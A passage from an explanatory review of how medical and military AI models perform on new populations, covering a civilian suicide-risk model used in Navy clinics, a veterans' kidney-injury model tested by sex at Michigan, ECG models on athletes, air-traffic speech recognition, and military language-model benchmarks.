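| Retrained | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.00037 |
| Retrained and recalibrated | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.00032 |
| Retrained with military variables | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.00035 |
| Retrained with military variables, then recalibrated | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.00029 |

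Retraining made by far the largest difference. It improved the ranking. It also removed most of the calibration error, because the new model learned from all visits instead of a sample with a high proportion of cases. Recalibration then corrected the small remaining error.

The study doesn't report results for the simplest correction, recalibrating the civilian model without retraining it. Recalibration would have left the AUROC at 0.77 but should have removed nearly all of the excess Brier score, as a similar step did at Vanderbilt.

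The military variables added little. In *USU Study Leverages Machine Learning to Improve Suicide Risk Detection in Soldiers*, Mason (2025) reports a similar finding from an Army study. Aptitude-test scores and data on soldiers' home neighborhoods did not significantly improve a model that already used medical and personnel records.

The Navy's published figures for time in service also conflict with those for age. They show that 42% of members had at least 15 years of service, but only 28% were aged 30 or over. This may be a labeling mistake in the table that never affected the model, but someone should check it before concluding that time in service is of little use.

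### Why 0.92 became 0.74

An area under the precision-recall curve of 0.62 is implausibly high for an event that follows one visit in 1,700. Ripperger and colleagues suspected that the retrained model was overfitted, and two further tests support that suspicion.

In the first test, a model was trained on two years of clinic visits and tested on the next three years. Its AUROC was 0.74 for people in the training data and 0.75 for everyone else. The area under its precision-recall curve was 0.003, slightly below the civilian model's 0.004. Since the model did no better on people in its training data, memorizing individuals cannot explain the difference between 0.92 and 0.74.

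A shortage of training data might explain it. The clinics had 1,456 visits that preceded suicidal behavior, and if these were spread evenly over the eleven years, two years would contain only about 265. But the second test makes this explanation less likely. Ripperger and colleagues trained another model at a single clinic, Little Creek, which had just 230 such visits. Its AUROC was 0.96 at Little Creek and 0.90 at the other clinics, where they excluded everyone who had ever visited Little Creek.

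The Little Creek model was trained on one clinic across all years, while the first model was trained on all clinics but only two years. Predicting later years therefore seems to have been harder than predicting other clinics. Coding habits, prescribing and the amount of history on file all change over time, and ordinary cross-validation hides this by mixing early and late visits in every fold. A hospital can only use a model on future patients, so 0.74 to 0.75 is a better estimate than 0.92 of how well a retrained model would perform.

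The Little Creek test also shows why one performance measure isn't enough. At the other clinics, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.90, but the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 0.58 to 0.01. The model still usually ranked true cases above other visits, but the visits it scored highest were no longer mostly true cases.

The comparison with the civilian model is also imperfect, because that model's 0.77 covers all eleven years, while the retrained model was tested on only three. The fairest test would run both models on the same later visits.

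### Which predictors changed

Ripperger and colleagues ranked the inputs by how much each contributed to the trees' decisions.

| Input | Rank in civilian model | Rank after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 | 11 |
| Race, in Vanderbilt's categories | 4 | 1,248 |
| Outpatient visits, past year | 6 | 1 |
| Recurrent severe depression | 8 | 56 |
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 14 | 44 |
| Outpatient visits, 1–2 years ago | 20 | 2 |
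| Outpatient visits, 2–3 years ago | 45 | 3 |
| Opioid-type drugs | 74 | 9 |

Age probably lost importance because 84% of the Navy patients were under 35, which leaves less variation for a model to use. Codes for past self-poisoning also fell, from second and third place to 99th and 50th. The inputs that rose were mostly measures of how much care a person had received.

These rankings are only a rough guide, because this measure of importance tends to favor inputs with many possible values, such as visit counts. But a model that relies on visit counts is vulnerable to changes in how clinics work. If a clinic starts requiring an extra annual appointment, the counts rise even though the patients' risk hasn't changed.

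### How many people to screen

The number needed to screen, the reciprocal of the positive predictive value, is how many flagged cases clinicians must follow up to find one true case. Among the 10% of cases with the highest predicted risk, it was 366 for the civilian model and 200 for the retrained model that included military variables. If clinicians chose branch-clinic visits at random, it would be about 1,700.

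If each tenth contains the same number of visits, the civilian model would flag about 22,000 branch-clinic visits a year. About 60 of those would precede suicidal behavior, which is just under half of all the visits that do. If a screening conversation takes one minute, as Walsh and colleagues assume, the extra work would be about 360 hours a year. That is manageable if a flag only prompts a conversation, but putting flags on sailors' records would be harder to justify because 365 of every 366 would be false alarms.

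The figure of 200 is probably too optimistic, since it comes from the cross-validation that produced the AUROC of 0.92. *Machine Learning Applications Related to Suicide in Military and Veterans* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies and found AUROCs mostly around 0.80 to 0.85, but many of the papers omitted the positive predictive value. The Navy results show why that omission matters, since the model had an AUROC of 0.77 but a positive predictive value of 0.3% even among the highest-risk visits.

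### Is a civilian model enough?

Ripperger and colleagues conclude that a civilian model might not need retraining before the next steps toward its use. Their best evidence is the test on data from later years, in which a model trained on Navy records did no better than the civilian one.

The study's figures also support a more cautious reading. The civilian model needed at least recalibration on local outcomes before anyone could use its probabilities. The Little Creek model's AUROC of 0.90 at other clinics suggests that Navy records contain useful information that the civilian model misses, even if that information goes out of date. Regular retraining might capture some of it, but the study tested only one split between earlier and later years.

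Of the 6,529 members with recorded suicidal behavior, 59% had no medical visit on the day of the behavior or in the 30 days before it. No model that runs only at visits could have flagged them in that period, however accurate it was.

The results therefore support starting with a civilian model and recalibrating it, but they don't show that military data are unnecessary.

### Under-reporting and the recorded outcome

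All of these results depend on the diagnosis codes being correct. Mason reports that 99.8% of soldiers denied having suicidal thoughts at their annual health assessment, as did 95% of those who attempted suicide in the next six months. Some of those who attempted suicide may have been telling the truth at the time of the assessment. But the 0.2% of soldiers who reported suicidal thoughts accounted for 5% of those who later made an attempt, so reporting such thoughts was a strong but rare warning sign.

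A suicide attempt that needs medical treatment is harder to hide than suicidal thoughts, but a patient can still hide the intent. Kumar, Viszolay and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Uncoded Self-Harm in Veterans' Electronic Health Records*, note that hospital staff often code an injury as accidental when the record doesn't clearly state the intent. A sailor who fears losing their career has a reason to say the injury was an accident.

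Kumar and colleagues estimate that diagnosis codes capture only 23% of the self-harm documented in veterans' records. That figure may not apply to the Navy, because the veterans' health system also records self-harm in separate standard forms. If Navy codes did miss a similar share, the true frequency would be about 1.1% of visits instead of 0.26%, and a model recalibrated to the codes would estimate only about a quarter of the true risk.

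Codes can also indicate suicide attempts that didn't happen. In the original Vanderbilt data, experts found no definite suicide attempt in 35% of the charts with a self-injury code. This problem was much smaller in the 2021 trial, which used a newer coding system, but most of the Navy data came from years when the older system was in use.

Under-reporting does more damage when its rate differs between groups. Suppose frequent and infrequent clinic users each make 50,000 visits, and 1% of the visits in each group precede suicidal behavior. Staff record half of the cases among frequent users, whom they know well, and a tenth of those among infrequent users. The records show 250 cases in the first group and 50 in the second. A model trained on these records would rate frequent users as five times as risky. Its AUROC would be 0.67 when measured against the recorded outcomes, but 0.5 against the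 true ones.

Unrecorded suicidal behavior could have made retraining look more effective than it was. A model trained on Navy records can learn whose suicidal behavior gets recorded, which raises its score when it is tested on the same kind of records. When the civilian model flags someone who concealed an attempt, the flag is counted as a false alarm. The importance of visit counts after retraining fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since people in distress may also seek more care. Expert review of a random sample of charts, including charts without a self-injury code, would recover some of the missing cases, but not attempts that a sailor never mentioned to anyone.

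### Work since the Navy study

*Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* (Haroz, Rebman and colleagues, 2024) tested the Vanderbilt model at an Indian Health Service site in the Southwest. The model's AUROC for predicting suicide attempts within 90 days was 0.68, barely above the 0.66 of the site's existing screening. A second civilian model, from the Mental Health Research Network, reached 0.81. The 10% of visits that the Vanderbilt model ranked as highest risk included 20% of the visits that preceded an attempt, compared with 51% for the other model. Both models were poorly calibrated at first, but recalibration corrected this.

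Haroz and colleagues suspect that the Vanderbilt model did worse because it relies more on counts of visits and billing codes, which vary with local practice. The other model uses fewer inputs, chosen from known risk factors such as depression and past attempts. Both models were trained on mostly non-Native populations, so the choice of inputs may have mattered more than the training population. A military hospital should therefore compare several civilian models before deciding to build its own.

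*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of the model in Vanderbilt neurology clinics, which alerted clinicians when a patient's predicted risk was 2% or more. Clinicians chose to screen in 42% of encounters with a pop-up alert and 4% of those with only an icon on the screen. The records showed no suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group over the next 30 days, so the trial can't show whether the alerts prevent harm. The 2% threshold also depends on calibration, and would be meaningless with the uncorrected Navy scores, which averaged at least 10%.

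The Army is using models built from its own records, as the Department of Veterans Affairs already does for veterans. *SAFEGUARD* (Nassif, Adler and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses these models to select soldiers for group training after annual health assessments and for individual support after psychiatric hospital stays. Trials planned for fiscal years 2026 to 2028 will test whether the program reduces suicidal behavior.

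## A kidney model trained on veterans, and models used on other distinct groups

Military patients can also be the population a model is trained on. In 2019 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) published a model for predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, built from the records of 703,782 veterans. About 94% of them were men. In an ordinary hospital, about half the patients would be women, who were rare in the model's training data.

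### DeepMind's model and the Michigan version

Doctors usually diagnose acute kidney injury from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The rise can take a day or two to appear, and by then the damage may be hard to reverse. To warn doctors earlier, Tomašev, Glorot and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network that continually updates each patient's risk over the next 48 hours, described in *A clinically applicable approach to continuous prediction of future acute kidney injury*. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network predicted 55.8% of injuries.

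DeepMind didn't release the model, so researchers at the University of Michigan built their own version. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) published the results in *Generalizability of an acute kidney injury prediction model across health systems*, and Cao's 2024 dissertation, *Development and Validation of Transportable, Clinically Applicable and Scalable Machine Learning Models*, gives more detail. The VA computers available to them lacked the graphics processors needed to train the neural network efficiently, so they rebuilt a simpler gradient-boosted model from the same DeepMind study.

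The copy is weaker than the original. It has 1,467 inputs instead of 3,599 and no billing codes. Its AUROC for predicting any kidney injury in veterans was 0.820, compared with 0.889 for DeepMind's gradient-boosted model and 0.921 for DeepMind's neural network. The Fierce Biotech headline *'Troubling' study finds Google's kidney disease-predicting AI performs worse in women* is a little misleading, because the Michigan team never ran Google's model. But DeepMind had already found a similar problem in its own test, where the neural network's sensitivity was 44.8% in women and 56.0% in men.

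Cao and colleagues used 278,813 hospital stays from 118 VA hospitals, one per patient, and 165,359 stays at the University of Michigan. The Michigan patients were younger, averaging 57 years old compared with 69 for the veterans, and half were women. Kidney injuries occurred in 16.1% of the Michigan stays and 10.4% of the VA stays. The team trained the model on 64% of the veterans, then tested it on another 20% and on 60% of the Michigan stays. Every six hours, for up to a week, the model estimated the patient's risk of each stage of injury over the next 48 hours.

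### Results for women and men

The stages depend on how far creatinine rises above the patient's usual level. Creatinine at least doubles in stage 2 and more than triples in stage 3. The most severe category is for patients who need dialysis. The table gives the AUROC for each level of severity.

| Severity | Women veterans | Men veterans | Michigan women | Michigan men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
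| Stage 2 or worse | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Stage 3 or worse | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Dialysis | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The model predicted any kidney injury slightly better at Michigan than among veterans, and equally well for both sexes at Michigan. Such models usually do worse on data from elsewhere. Bakhit and colleagues reviewed 13 recent kidney-injury models and found AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.99 on the developers' own data and 0.58 to 0.87 on other data. Only one model, tested on a small group of children, did better on the other data. The Michigan patients' wider range of ages may have made them easier to rank by risk.

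The worst result of the move was for stage 2 or worse, where the AUROC fell from 0.77 to about 0.65 in women and men alike. Cao doesn't explain why.

The gap in the model's performance between men and women is clearest at stage 3. The model already worked less well for the few women in the source population, so the move to a population with more women was not the whole problem. Its AUROC was higher for women at Michigan (0.76) than for women veterans (0.71), although that difference could be due to chance.

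The model showed a clear performance gap for only one demographic characteristic, sex. It performed about equally well across racial groups, which Cao attributes to the relatively high share of Black patients among the veterans, about 20%.

The model also overestimated the risk at Michigan at every stage. Prior shift alone would have made it underestimate the risk of stage 2, because injuries that severe were about twice as common at Michigan. Part of the reason may be how the two datasets recorded other illnesses. Veterans' existing conditions came from the year before admission, while Michigan patients' came from the current stay. That could help explain why 26% of Michigan stays had a record of heart failure, compared with 14% of veterans' stays, even though the Michigan patients were 12 years younger. A model that had learned the risk associated with a heart failure record from the veterans'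 data would then give too many Michigan patients a high risk.

### Ten more trees

A gradient-boosted model grows one tree at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. This makes it easy to resume training on new patients. Cao and colleagues took the finished model of 160 trees and continued training it on 33,077 Michigan stays, about half of them women's. They stopped when more trees no longer improved predictions for a separate group of Michigan patients, which happened after ten. (Each "tree" here is a set of five, one for each outcome from no injury to dialysis.)

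The ten trees recovered most of the performance lost at Michigan. The AUROC for stage 2 or worse rose from 0.655 to 0.818. Recalibrating the stage 2 risks could not have produced this improvement in ranking. Calibration improved too. Only the prediction of dialysis got worse, with its AUROC falling from 0.956 to 0.935. In the University of Michigan's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*, Cao recommends this approach to hospitals that want to benefit from a large existing model without building their own.

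The team then ran the extended model on the veterans again. The table gives the AUROC for stage 3 or worse.

| Patients and model | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, original model | 0.763 | 0.827 | 0.064 |
| Michigan, ten trees added | 0.855 | 0.886 | 0.030 |
| Veterans, original model | 0.711 | 0.839 | 0.128 |
| Veterans, ten trees added | 0.691 | 0.828 | 0.138 |

The gap between women and men halved at Michigan but widened slightly among veterans. Cao told the university this was somewhat surprising. If the model had done badly in women only because its training data included too few of them, adding thousands more should have improved its predictions for women everywhere.

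The gap widened by only one percentage point, which is too little to mean much when the 95% confidence interval for women veterans extends about six points either way. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because it treats each six-hour prediction as independent. Only 94 women veterans in the study reached stage 3, so the test group probably had about 20, who together supplied 88 positive predictions. If each woman counted only once, the margin of error would be about 13 points, as large as the gap. The safest conclusion is that training on Michigan patients did not help women veterans.

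### Matching the women

One possible explanation is that the women veterans differed from the women at Michigan. They were three years older on average, and 59% were white, compared with 81% at Michigan. Their records also showed much less heart failure (6.5% compared with 23.2%).

To test this explanation, Cao and colleagues resampled the Michigan women, choosing some more often than others, until the group nearly matched the women veterans in average age and in the shares of patients who were white, had severe chronic kidney disease or had heart failure. If those characteristics caused the poor results, the model should have done badly in the matched group too. But its AUROC for stage 3 or worse in that group was 0.856, almost the same as the 0.855 for all Michigan women and far above the 0.691 for women veterans.

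The result makes it less likely that the four matched characteristics are the cause. Cao considers differences in medical practice a more likely explanation. For example, if VA doctors ordered blood tests for women at different points in an illness, the same readings could indicate a different risk, which would be a concept shift.

However, the matching covered only four characteristics and left out others, such as the reason for admission. It also relied on different definitions of existing illness. A diagnosis made during the stay counted at Michigan but not at the VA, so Michigan women may have been healthier than women veterans with the same low recorded rate of heart failure.

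A shortage of data on women veterans also remains a possible explanation. The Michigan patients made up for the shortage of women in general, but not of women veterans. The original training data probably included only about 60 of them who reached stage 3. If women veterans' records differ from other women's, the direct remedy is to train on more of those records. The study had only one year of VA admissions. Several more years would test this explanation and make the test results less uncertain.

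An average over the source population can also hide differences between hospitals. The original model's AUROC for any injury ranged from 0.615 to 0.985 across VA hospitals, far more than the difference between the VA as a whole and Michigan. Some of that variation is chance, since some hospitals contributed few patients. In a statement quoted by Fierce Biotech, the VA said it was still studying several approaches before deciding whether any model was suitable for use.

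### Athletes' hearts

Athletes are fitter than most patients, but hard training slows the resting pulse and changes the heart's electrical signals, so a healthy athlete's electrocardiogram (ECG) can look like a sick patient's. Mistaking these changes for disease can end an athlete's career, and missing real disease can lead to sudden death during exercise.

*ECG foundation models for cardiovascular screening* (Goelz, Lang and colleagues, 2026) tested three foundation models, which learn general patterns from huge collections of ECGs before someone adapts them to a task. The team fine-tuned all three on 87,662 general clinical ECGs from patients with an average age of 59. They then tested the models on other ECGs from the same collection, on a Brazilian collection, and on ECGs from 43 male professional soccer players in Munich with an average age of 20. The figures below are averages across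 ECG findings.

| Model | AUROC, clinical | AUROC, Brazil | AUROC, athletes | Sensitivity, clinical | Sensitivity, athletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 89% | 36% |
| HuBERT-ECG | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 81% | 46% |
| ECGFounder | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 86% | 57% |

Performance did not visibly drop on another continent, although the Brazilian test covered only six findings. In athletes, the AUROC fell by 0.13 to 0.21 and sensitivity fell by much more. Goelz and colleagues cite a similar result for models trained in hospitals to detect specific diseases. Their AUROCs fell from 0.85–0.92 to about 0.70 in athletes.

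The averages conceal a strange pattern. These are the best model's results for six of the findings.

| Finding | Athletes with it (of 43) | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus arrhythmia (pulse varies, usually harmlessly) | 9 | 100% | 0.95 |
| Sinus bradycardia (slow pulse, normal origin) | 18 | 89% | 0.87 |
| Incomplete right bundle branch block | 19 | 74% | 0.80 |
| Complete right bundle branch block | 20 | 25% | 0.83 |
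| Bundle branch block, side not specified | 18 | 0% | 0.76 |
| Bradycardia, type not specified | 17 | 0% | 0.72 |

A model that finds 89% of slow pulses under a specific label but none under the broader label "bradycardia" can still detect a slow pulse. The broader label was on 0.32% of the training recordings and 39.5% of the athletes'. Goelz and colleagues suggest that the models learned it as a sign of disease, which athletes don't have. A simpler explanation is that the people who labeled the training data seldom used the broad term when a more specific one was available. The label for a normal rhythm has the same problem. The Munich cardiologist gave it to all 43 athletes, but in the training data it applied only when there was no other rhythm diagnosis, so the models did not assign it to many of the athletes with a slow pulse.

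Some of the lost sensitivity therefore comes from disagreement about labels. A single athlete can also change the average substantially, because every finding counts equally, however rare it is. Two of the 11 findings occurred in one athlete each. ECGFounder detected both, and those two detections account for 18 percentage points of its 57% average.

Another part of the loss comes from the threshold. With ECG-FM, a threshold far below 50% would have found many of the missed bradycardia cases, because the model's AUROC for bradycardia was 0.81, meaning it usually gave athletes with the label higher scores than athletes without it. Goelz and colleagues conclude that a lower threshold would not recover the missed cases, because nearly all of them had predicted probabilities below 10%. That conclusion does hold for HuBERT-ECG, whose AUROC of 0.47 was no better than chance.

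The failure on bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to one side of the heart, is more worrying. A block on the right is often harmless in athletes, but one on the left usually indicates heart disease. The unspecified label can include either, so a screening program that trusted these models might reassure an athlete who needed more tests.

The team did not fine-tune the models on athletes because 43 recordings are too few. They estimate that adaptation typically takes hundreds to a few thousand labeled ECGs. Human experts have already made a similar correction by changing their rules for interpreting ECGs. *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Electrocardiography for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy in Athletes* (Quirino, Duarte and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that applied European criteria from 2010 and international criteria from 2017 to the same ECGs from 563 athletes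 and 200 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle. With the newer criteria, specificity rose from 86.9% to 95.9% and sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 93%, which means about 50 fewer false alarms among the athletes and about five more missed patients.

Testing an AI system for the same disease in athletes is much harder. Quirino and colleagues searched nine databases and found one eligible study with results. It covered 845 athletes, of whom 99 had follow-up heart imaging and one had the disease. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 117,000 athletes to find the 139 cases needed to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within five percentage points.

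A general chatbot does not solve the shortage. In *ChatGPT's Limitations in Athlete ECG Interpretation*, a version of ChatGPT missed heart disease in 357 of 450 athletes with a confirmed diagnosis. Its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance, even for conditions that an ECG can reveal. Such a poor result may have little to do with athletes, since that version might have done as badly on anyone's ECG.

### Children

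Children differ from adults in anatomy and in the diseases they get, so they should be a demanding test for a model trained on adults. Goelz and colleagues cite a benchmark in which ECG foundation models had AUROCs of 0.883 to 0.898 in children. They argue from this that the soccer players' youth was not the main problem, and that the effects of athletic training on the heart are at least partly responsible.

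The comparison is suggestive, but the benchmark may have used different findings, and Goelz and colleagues don't say whether the models were first fine-tuned on data from children. If they were, the figures would measure how well adaptation works rather than how well a model trained on adults transfers to children.

When a group has enough records, developers can train a model on that group instead of transferring one from another population. One of the kidney models reviewed by Bakhit and colleagues was trained on 36,828 stays at Chinese children's hospitals. Its AUROC was 0.851 on its own data and 0.869 in the outside test. This shows that a model built for children can work at another hospital, but it doesn't show that an adult model would have done worse.

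### Air traffic controllers and pilots

Speech recognition shows performance before and after adaptation more clearly. Air traffic controllers speak quickly over noisy radios, using set phrases, call signs and local place names that are rare in ordinary speech. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

*An Eight-Layer Framework for Synthetic ATC Speech Generation* (2026) tested Whisper, OpenAI's general speech recognizer, on radio traffic at one airport (KDAB). Fine-tuning on less than an hour of recordings from the airport cut the word error rate from 66.8% to 26.1%. So little data probably helped this much because controllers at one airport use the same runways, routes and phrases all day, so even an hour covers much of the speech the model will need to transcribe. An error rate of 26% is still too high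 for air traffic control, where one wrong digit can matter.

Fine-tuning a speech recognition model may help only with speech like that used to train it. *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025) fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on speech from controllers with Southeast Asian accents. The model's word error rate was 9.8% on that kind of speech but 51.1% on another collection of air traffic recordings. Those recordings came from a different group of controllers, so using the model on them introduced a new population shift.

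A comparison of several kinds of speech suggests that fine-tuning helps most with the most formulaic kind. *Efficient domain-adaptation of Whisper on resource constrained devices* (2026) used the BLEU score, which measures how well sequences of words match a reference transcript on a scale from 0 to 100. Fine-tuning raised the score by 3 points for German speech (from 66 to 69), by 14 for medical speech (from 53 to 67), and by 75 for air traffic control, where the original score must have been 25 or lower.

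Some of that gain may come from how numbers are written. If a controller says "turn left heading two seven zero" and the recognizer writes "turn left heading 270", the transcript is correct, but a strict comparison counts one wrong word and two missing ones out of six, an error rate of 50%. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write numbers the way the reference does, which improves the score without making the model better at recognizing speech.

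*Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) found that Whisper had a word error rate of 68.5% on pilots' speech recorded in the cockpit. Fine-tuning about 1% of the model's parameters reduced the rate to 55.7%. Normalization, which converts equivalent spellings to a common form before comparing them, then reduced it to 26.3%. More than half of the errors that remained after fine-tuning were therefore differences in how the words were written. Comparing a general recognizer with an adapted one without first normalizing both transcripts will exaggerate the benefit of adaptation.

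### Comparison with the military cases

Several of these results resemble those for combat casualties and sailors. Ranking often transferred better than the threshold or the predicted risks, as it did when Ripperger and colleagues moved a civilian suicide-risk model to the Navy. Differences in record-keeping also looked like differences between people. "Existing illness" meant different things at the VA and at Michigan, and missing coma scores in the British military registry complicated the triage test. Checking what each field and label means in both populations takes little effort and is worth doing before any retraining.

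The results for women veterans point to a gap in the combat evidence. Xu and colleagues tested their triage model on military casualties, of whom about 125 (2.1%) were women. If 30% of those women were urgent cases, the model's sensitivity for women would be calculated from fewer than 40 people. The overall result could look just as good even if the model missed most of them.

The groups differ most in how easy it is to get correct answers for adapting a model. Hospital laboratories measure creatinine anyway, so Michigan could collect 33,077 labeled stays without asking doctors to label any. A person can transcribe an hour of radio traffic in a day or so, and listeners will mostly agree on the words. Serious heart disease in athletes is so rare that even a large screening program finds few cases. Combat medicine has a similar problem, because casualties are few in peacetime and the outcome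 may be recorded at a different hospital from the one that received the patient. Medics' radio reports are more like controllers' because they are brief, noisy and full of set phrases. An hour of transcribed recordings might considerably improve a model's accuracy on them, at least for units that sound like those recorded.

These cases also differ from military medicine in their standards for a correct answer. Kidney injury means the same thing at the VA and at Michigan, and a controller's words have one correct transcript. Only the athletes' ECGs required experts to change the standard, and they agreed on a single one for all athletes. In military medicine, the correct answer for the same casualty sometimes depends on whether the medic is under fire.

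## Language models tested on military vocabulary and rules

A language model has to know what military terms mean, whereas a speech recognizer only has to transcribe them correctly. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) reports that a NATO research team concluded that military chatbots need accurate knowledge of military language and jargon. A model can do well on military vocabulary and still be bad at following military rules, or the reverse.

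### How vocabulary causes errors

Some military abbreviations mean something else in civilian medical notes. *On-Premise Artificial Intelligence Decision Support for Prolonged Field Care in Contested Environments* (Tran, 2026) describes one expert as a former Special Forces medical sergeant, "MOS 18D". MOS stands for military occupational specialty, and 18D is the code for that job. In civilian notes, "mos" usually means months and "d" often means days.

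Other terms have a meaning fixed by doctrine, the armed forces' official guidance on how to operate. *SALUTE* (Park, In and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "dynamic target", which sounds natural but is incorrect. In doctrine, dynamic targeting is a process, while targets are classed as scheduled, on-call, unscheduled or unanticipated. A model that relied on ordinary English might take "dynamic target" to mean a moving target.

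A clinical note can combine several of these problems, as in this invented example: "18D reports GSW L thigh, TQ on 0640. CASEVAC held, EMCON. Continue PFC." A medical sergeant is treating a gunshot wound to the left thigh and put on a tourniquet at 6:40. Evacuation has to wait because the unit is restricting its radio signals (emission control), so the patient needs prolonged field care.

A model that has never learned "EMCON" might advise the medic to radio for help, which could reveal the unit's position. A model that takes "PFC" to mean private first class may know both meanings but wrongly default to the more common one. Taking an "expectant" casualty to be pregnant is the same kind of error.

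A model that doesn't know what a military term means needs more training or a document supplied with the question. If it knows the military meaning but defaults to another one, it may need only context, such as an instruction that the notes come from Army medics. Asking the model what the term means in the US Army is one way to distinguish the two errors. If it answers correctly but still misreads the note, it knows the meaning and is using the wrong default.

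Park and colleagues give a clear example of a model lacking knowledge. They asked why Secretary Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, considers a "blemish-free record" harmful to the military. The expected answer was that fear of mistakes discourages leaders from taking risks. Qwen3-8B, a small general model, questioned whether Hegseth had said this, named his predecessor instead and offered generic thoughts on honest communication. Telling the model to read the question as a soldier probably wouldn't have helped.

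### The SALUTE benchmark

SALUTE includes a test of military knowledge and a model trained to do well on it. Park and colleagues collected 8,119 American military publications and about 89,000 official news items from the United States and Britain. They set aside 1,200 passages for the test, 150 for each of eight kinds of question, such as explaining a concept, describing a procedure or interpreting a news event.

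A larger general model, Qwen3-30B, wrote 8,163 questions with reference answers from these passages, then turned them into four-option multiple-choice questions. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, removed questions that were unclear or unsupported by the passage, and multiple-choice questions that were too easy. This left 2,638 open-ended and 973 multiple-choice questions. Five practitioners from a defense company checked 400 of them and accepted them all, but under a lenient rule that allowed each question to fail one criterion.

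Another language model graded the open-ended answers from 0 to 100 for correctness, completeness, relevance and overall quality. The table gives the average of these four grades and the percentage of multiple-choice questions answered correctly.

| Model | Open-ended | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.5 | 70.2 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 53.5 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.2 | 77.3 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 56.5 | 71.6 |
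| Tulu-3-8B | 60.8 | 63.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.8 | 78.1 |
| Salute-LLM (8B) | 64.5 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 92.2 |

Salute-LLM, the specialized model, beat every general model of its size and one nearly four times larger. Style could explain some of this advantage, because Qwen3-30B wrote both the test's reference answers and the answers Salute-LLM trained on. But Qwen3-30B scored lower than Salute-LLM even though the reference answers were in its own style, so knowledge must matter too. Two people with defense experience graded answers to 100 of the questions and ranked Salute-LLM above both Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-8B.

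GPT-5 did best, although it had no special military training. Its multiple-choice score may be somewhat inflated, because GPT-5 helped choose the questions and discarded those whose answer key it marked as wrong.

### What each training step gained and lost

Park and colleagues built Salute-LLM from Qwen3-8B-Base, a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They first continued its general training on military documents, then trained it on questions and answers, and finally to prefer better answers over worse ones. They also ran general tests of knowledge, truthfulness, science and arithmetic to see whether the model had lost other abilities.

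| Stage | Military, open-ended | Military, multiple choice | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 56.0 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| After military documents | 60.7 | 78.5 | 63.0 |
| After questions and answers | 63.5 | 85.1 | 61.1 |
| After preference training | 64.5 | 86.0 | 63.4 |

The general scores here are averages over the five tests that all four versions took. Park and colleagues report a small overall gain, from 63.95 to 64.69, but their final figure includes an instruction-following test that the base model didn't take. On the five shared tests, the model lost about half a point, which is still small compared with its 14-point gain on military multiple-choice questions.

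The loss would have been larger without general examples in the training data. When the question-and-answer step used only military examples, the model averaged 56.0 on six general tests, compared with 61.7 when the data also included general examples. The general examples also raised accuracy on the military multiple-choice questions from 81.6% to 85.1%, so they can be worth including even when the only goal is to do well in the specialty.

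### EdgeRunner 20B against GPT-5

EdgeRunner 20B is a commercial model designed to run on a laptop without a network connection. The company EdgeRunner AI fine-tuned it from OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, using 1.6 million question-and-answer records that language models had written from military documents and websites. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with GPT-5 on four military tests, with each model at low, medium and high reasoning effort.

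A former Army cyber expert wrote the cyber test from scratch. AI helped produce the other three, and Army officers checked them. In the table, a win means EdgeRunner made significantly fewer errors than GPT-5 at the same level of effort, and a tie means the difference could be due to chance.

| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mainly infantry | 180 | Tie | Tie | Win |
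| Combat medicine | 446 | Tie | Tie | Loss |
| Cyber operations | 142 | Tie | Tie | Tie |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | Loss | Win | Win |

EdgeRunner's three wins, two losses and seven ties are a good result for a model that fits on a laptop. But a tie in a small test is weak evidence that two models are equal. For example, on the cyber test at medium effort, EdgeRunner made 39% more errors than GPT-5, and the difference still counted as a tie.

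EdgeRunner's clearest weakness was combat medicine, where it made about 69% more errors than GPT-5 at high effort. The company publishes only relative errors, not the actual scores, so the two error rates could be 1.7% and 1%, or 51% and 30%.

The published standard errors narrow the range, because the uncertainty of an error rate depends on the rate itself. If e is the error rate, n the number of answers and s the standard error as a fraction of e, then:

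e = 1 / (1 + n × s²)

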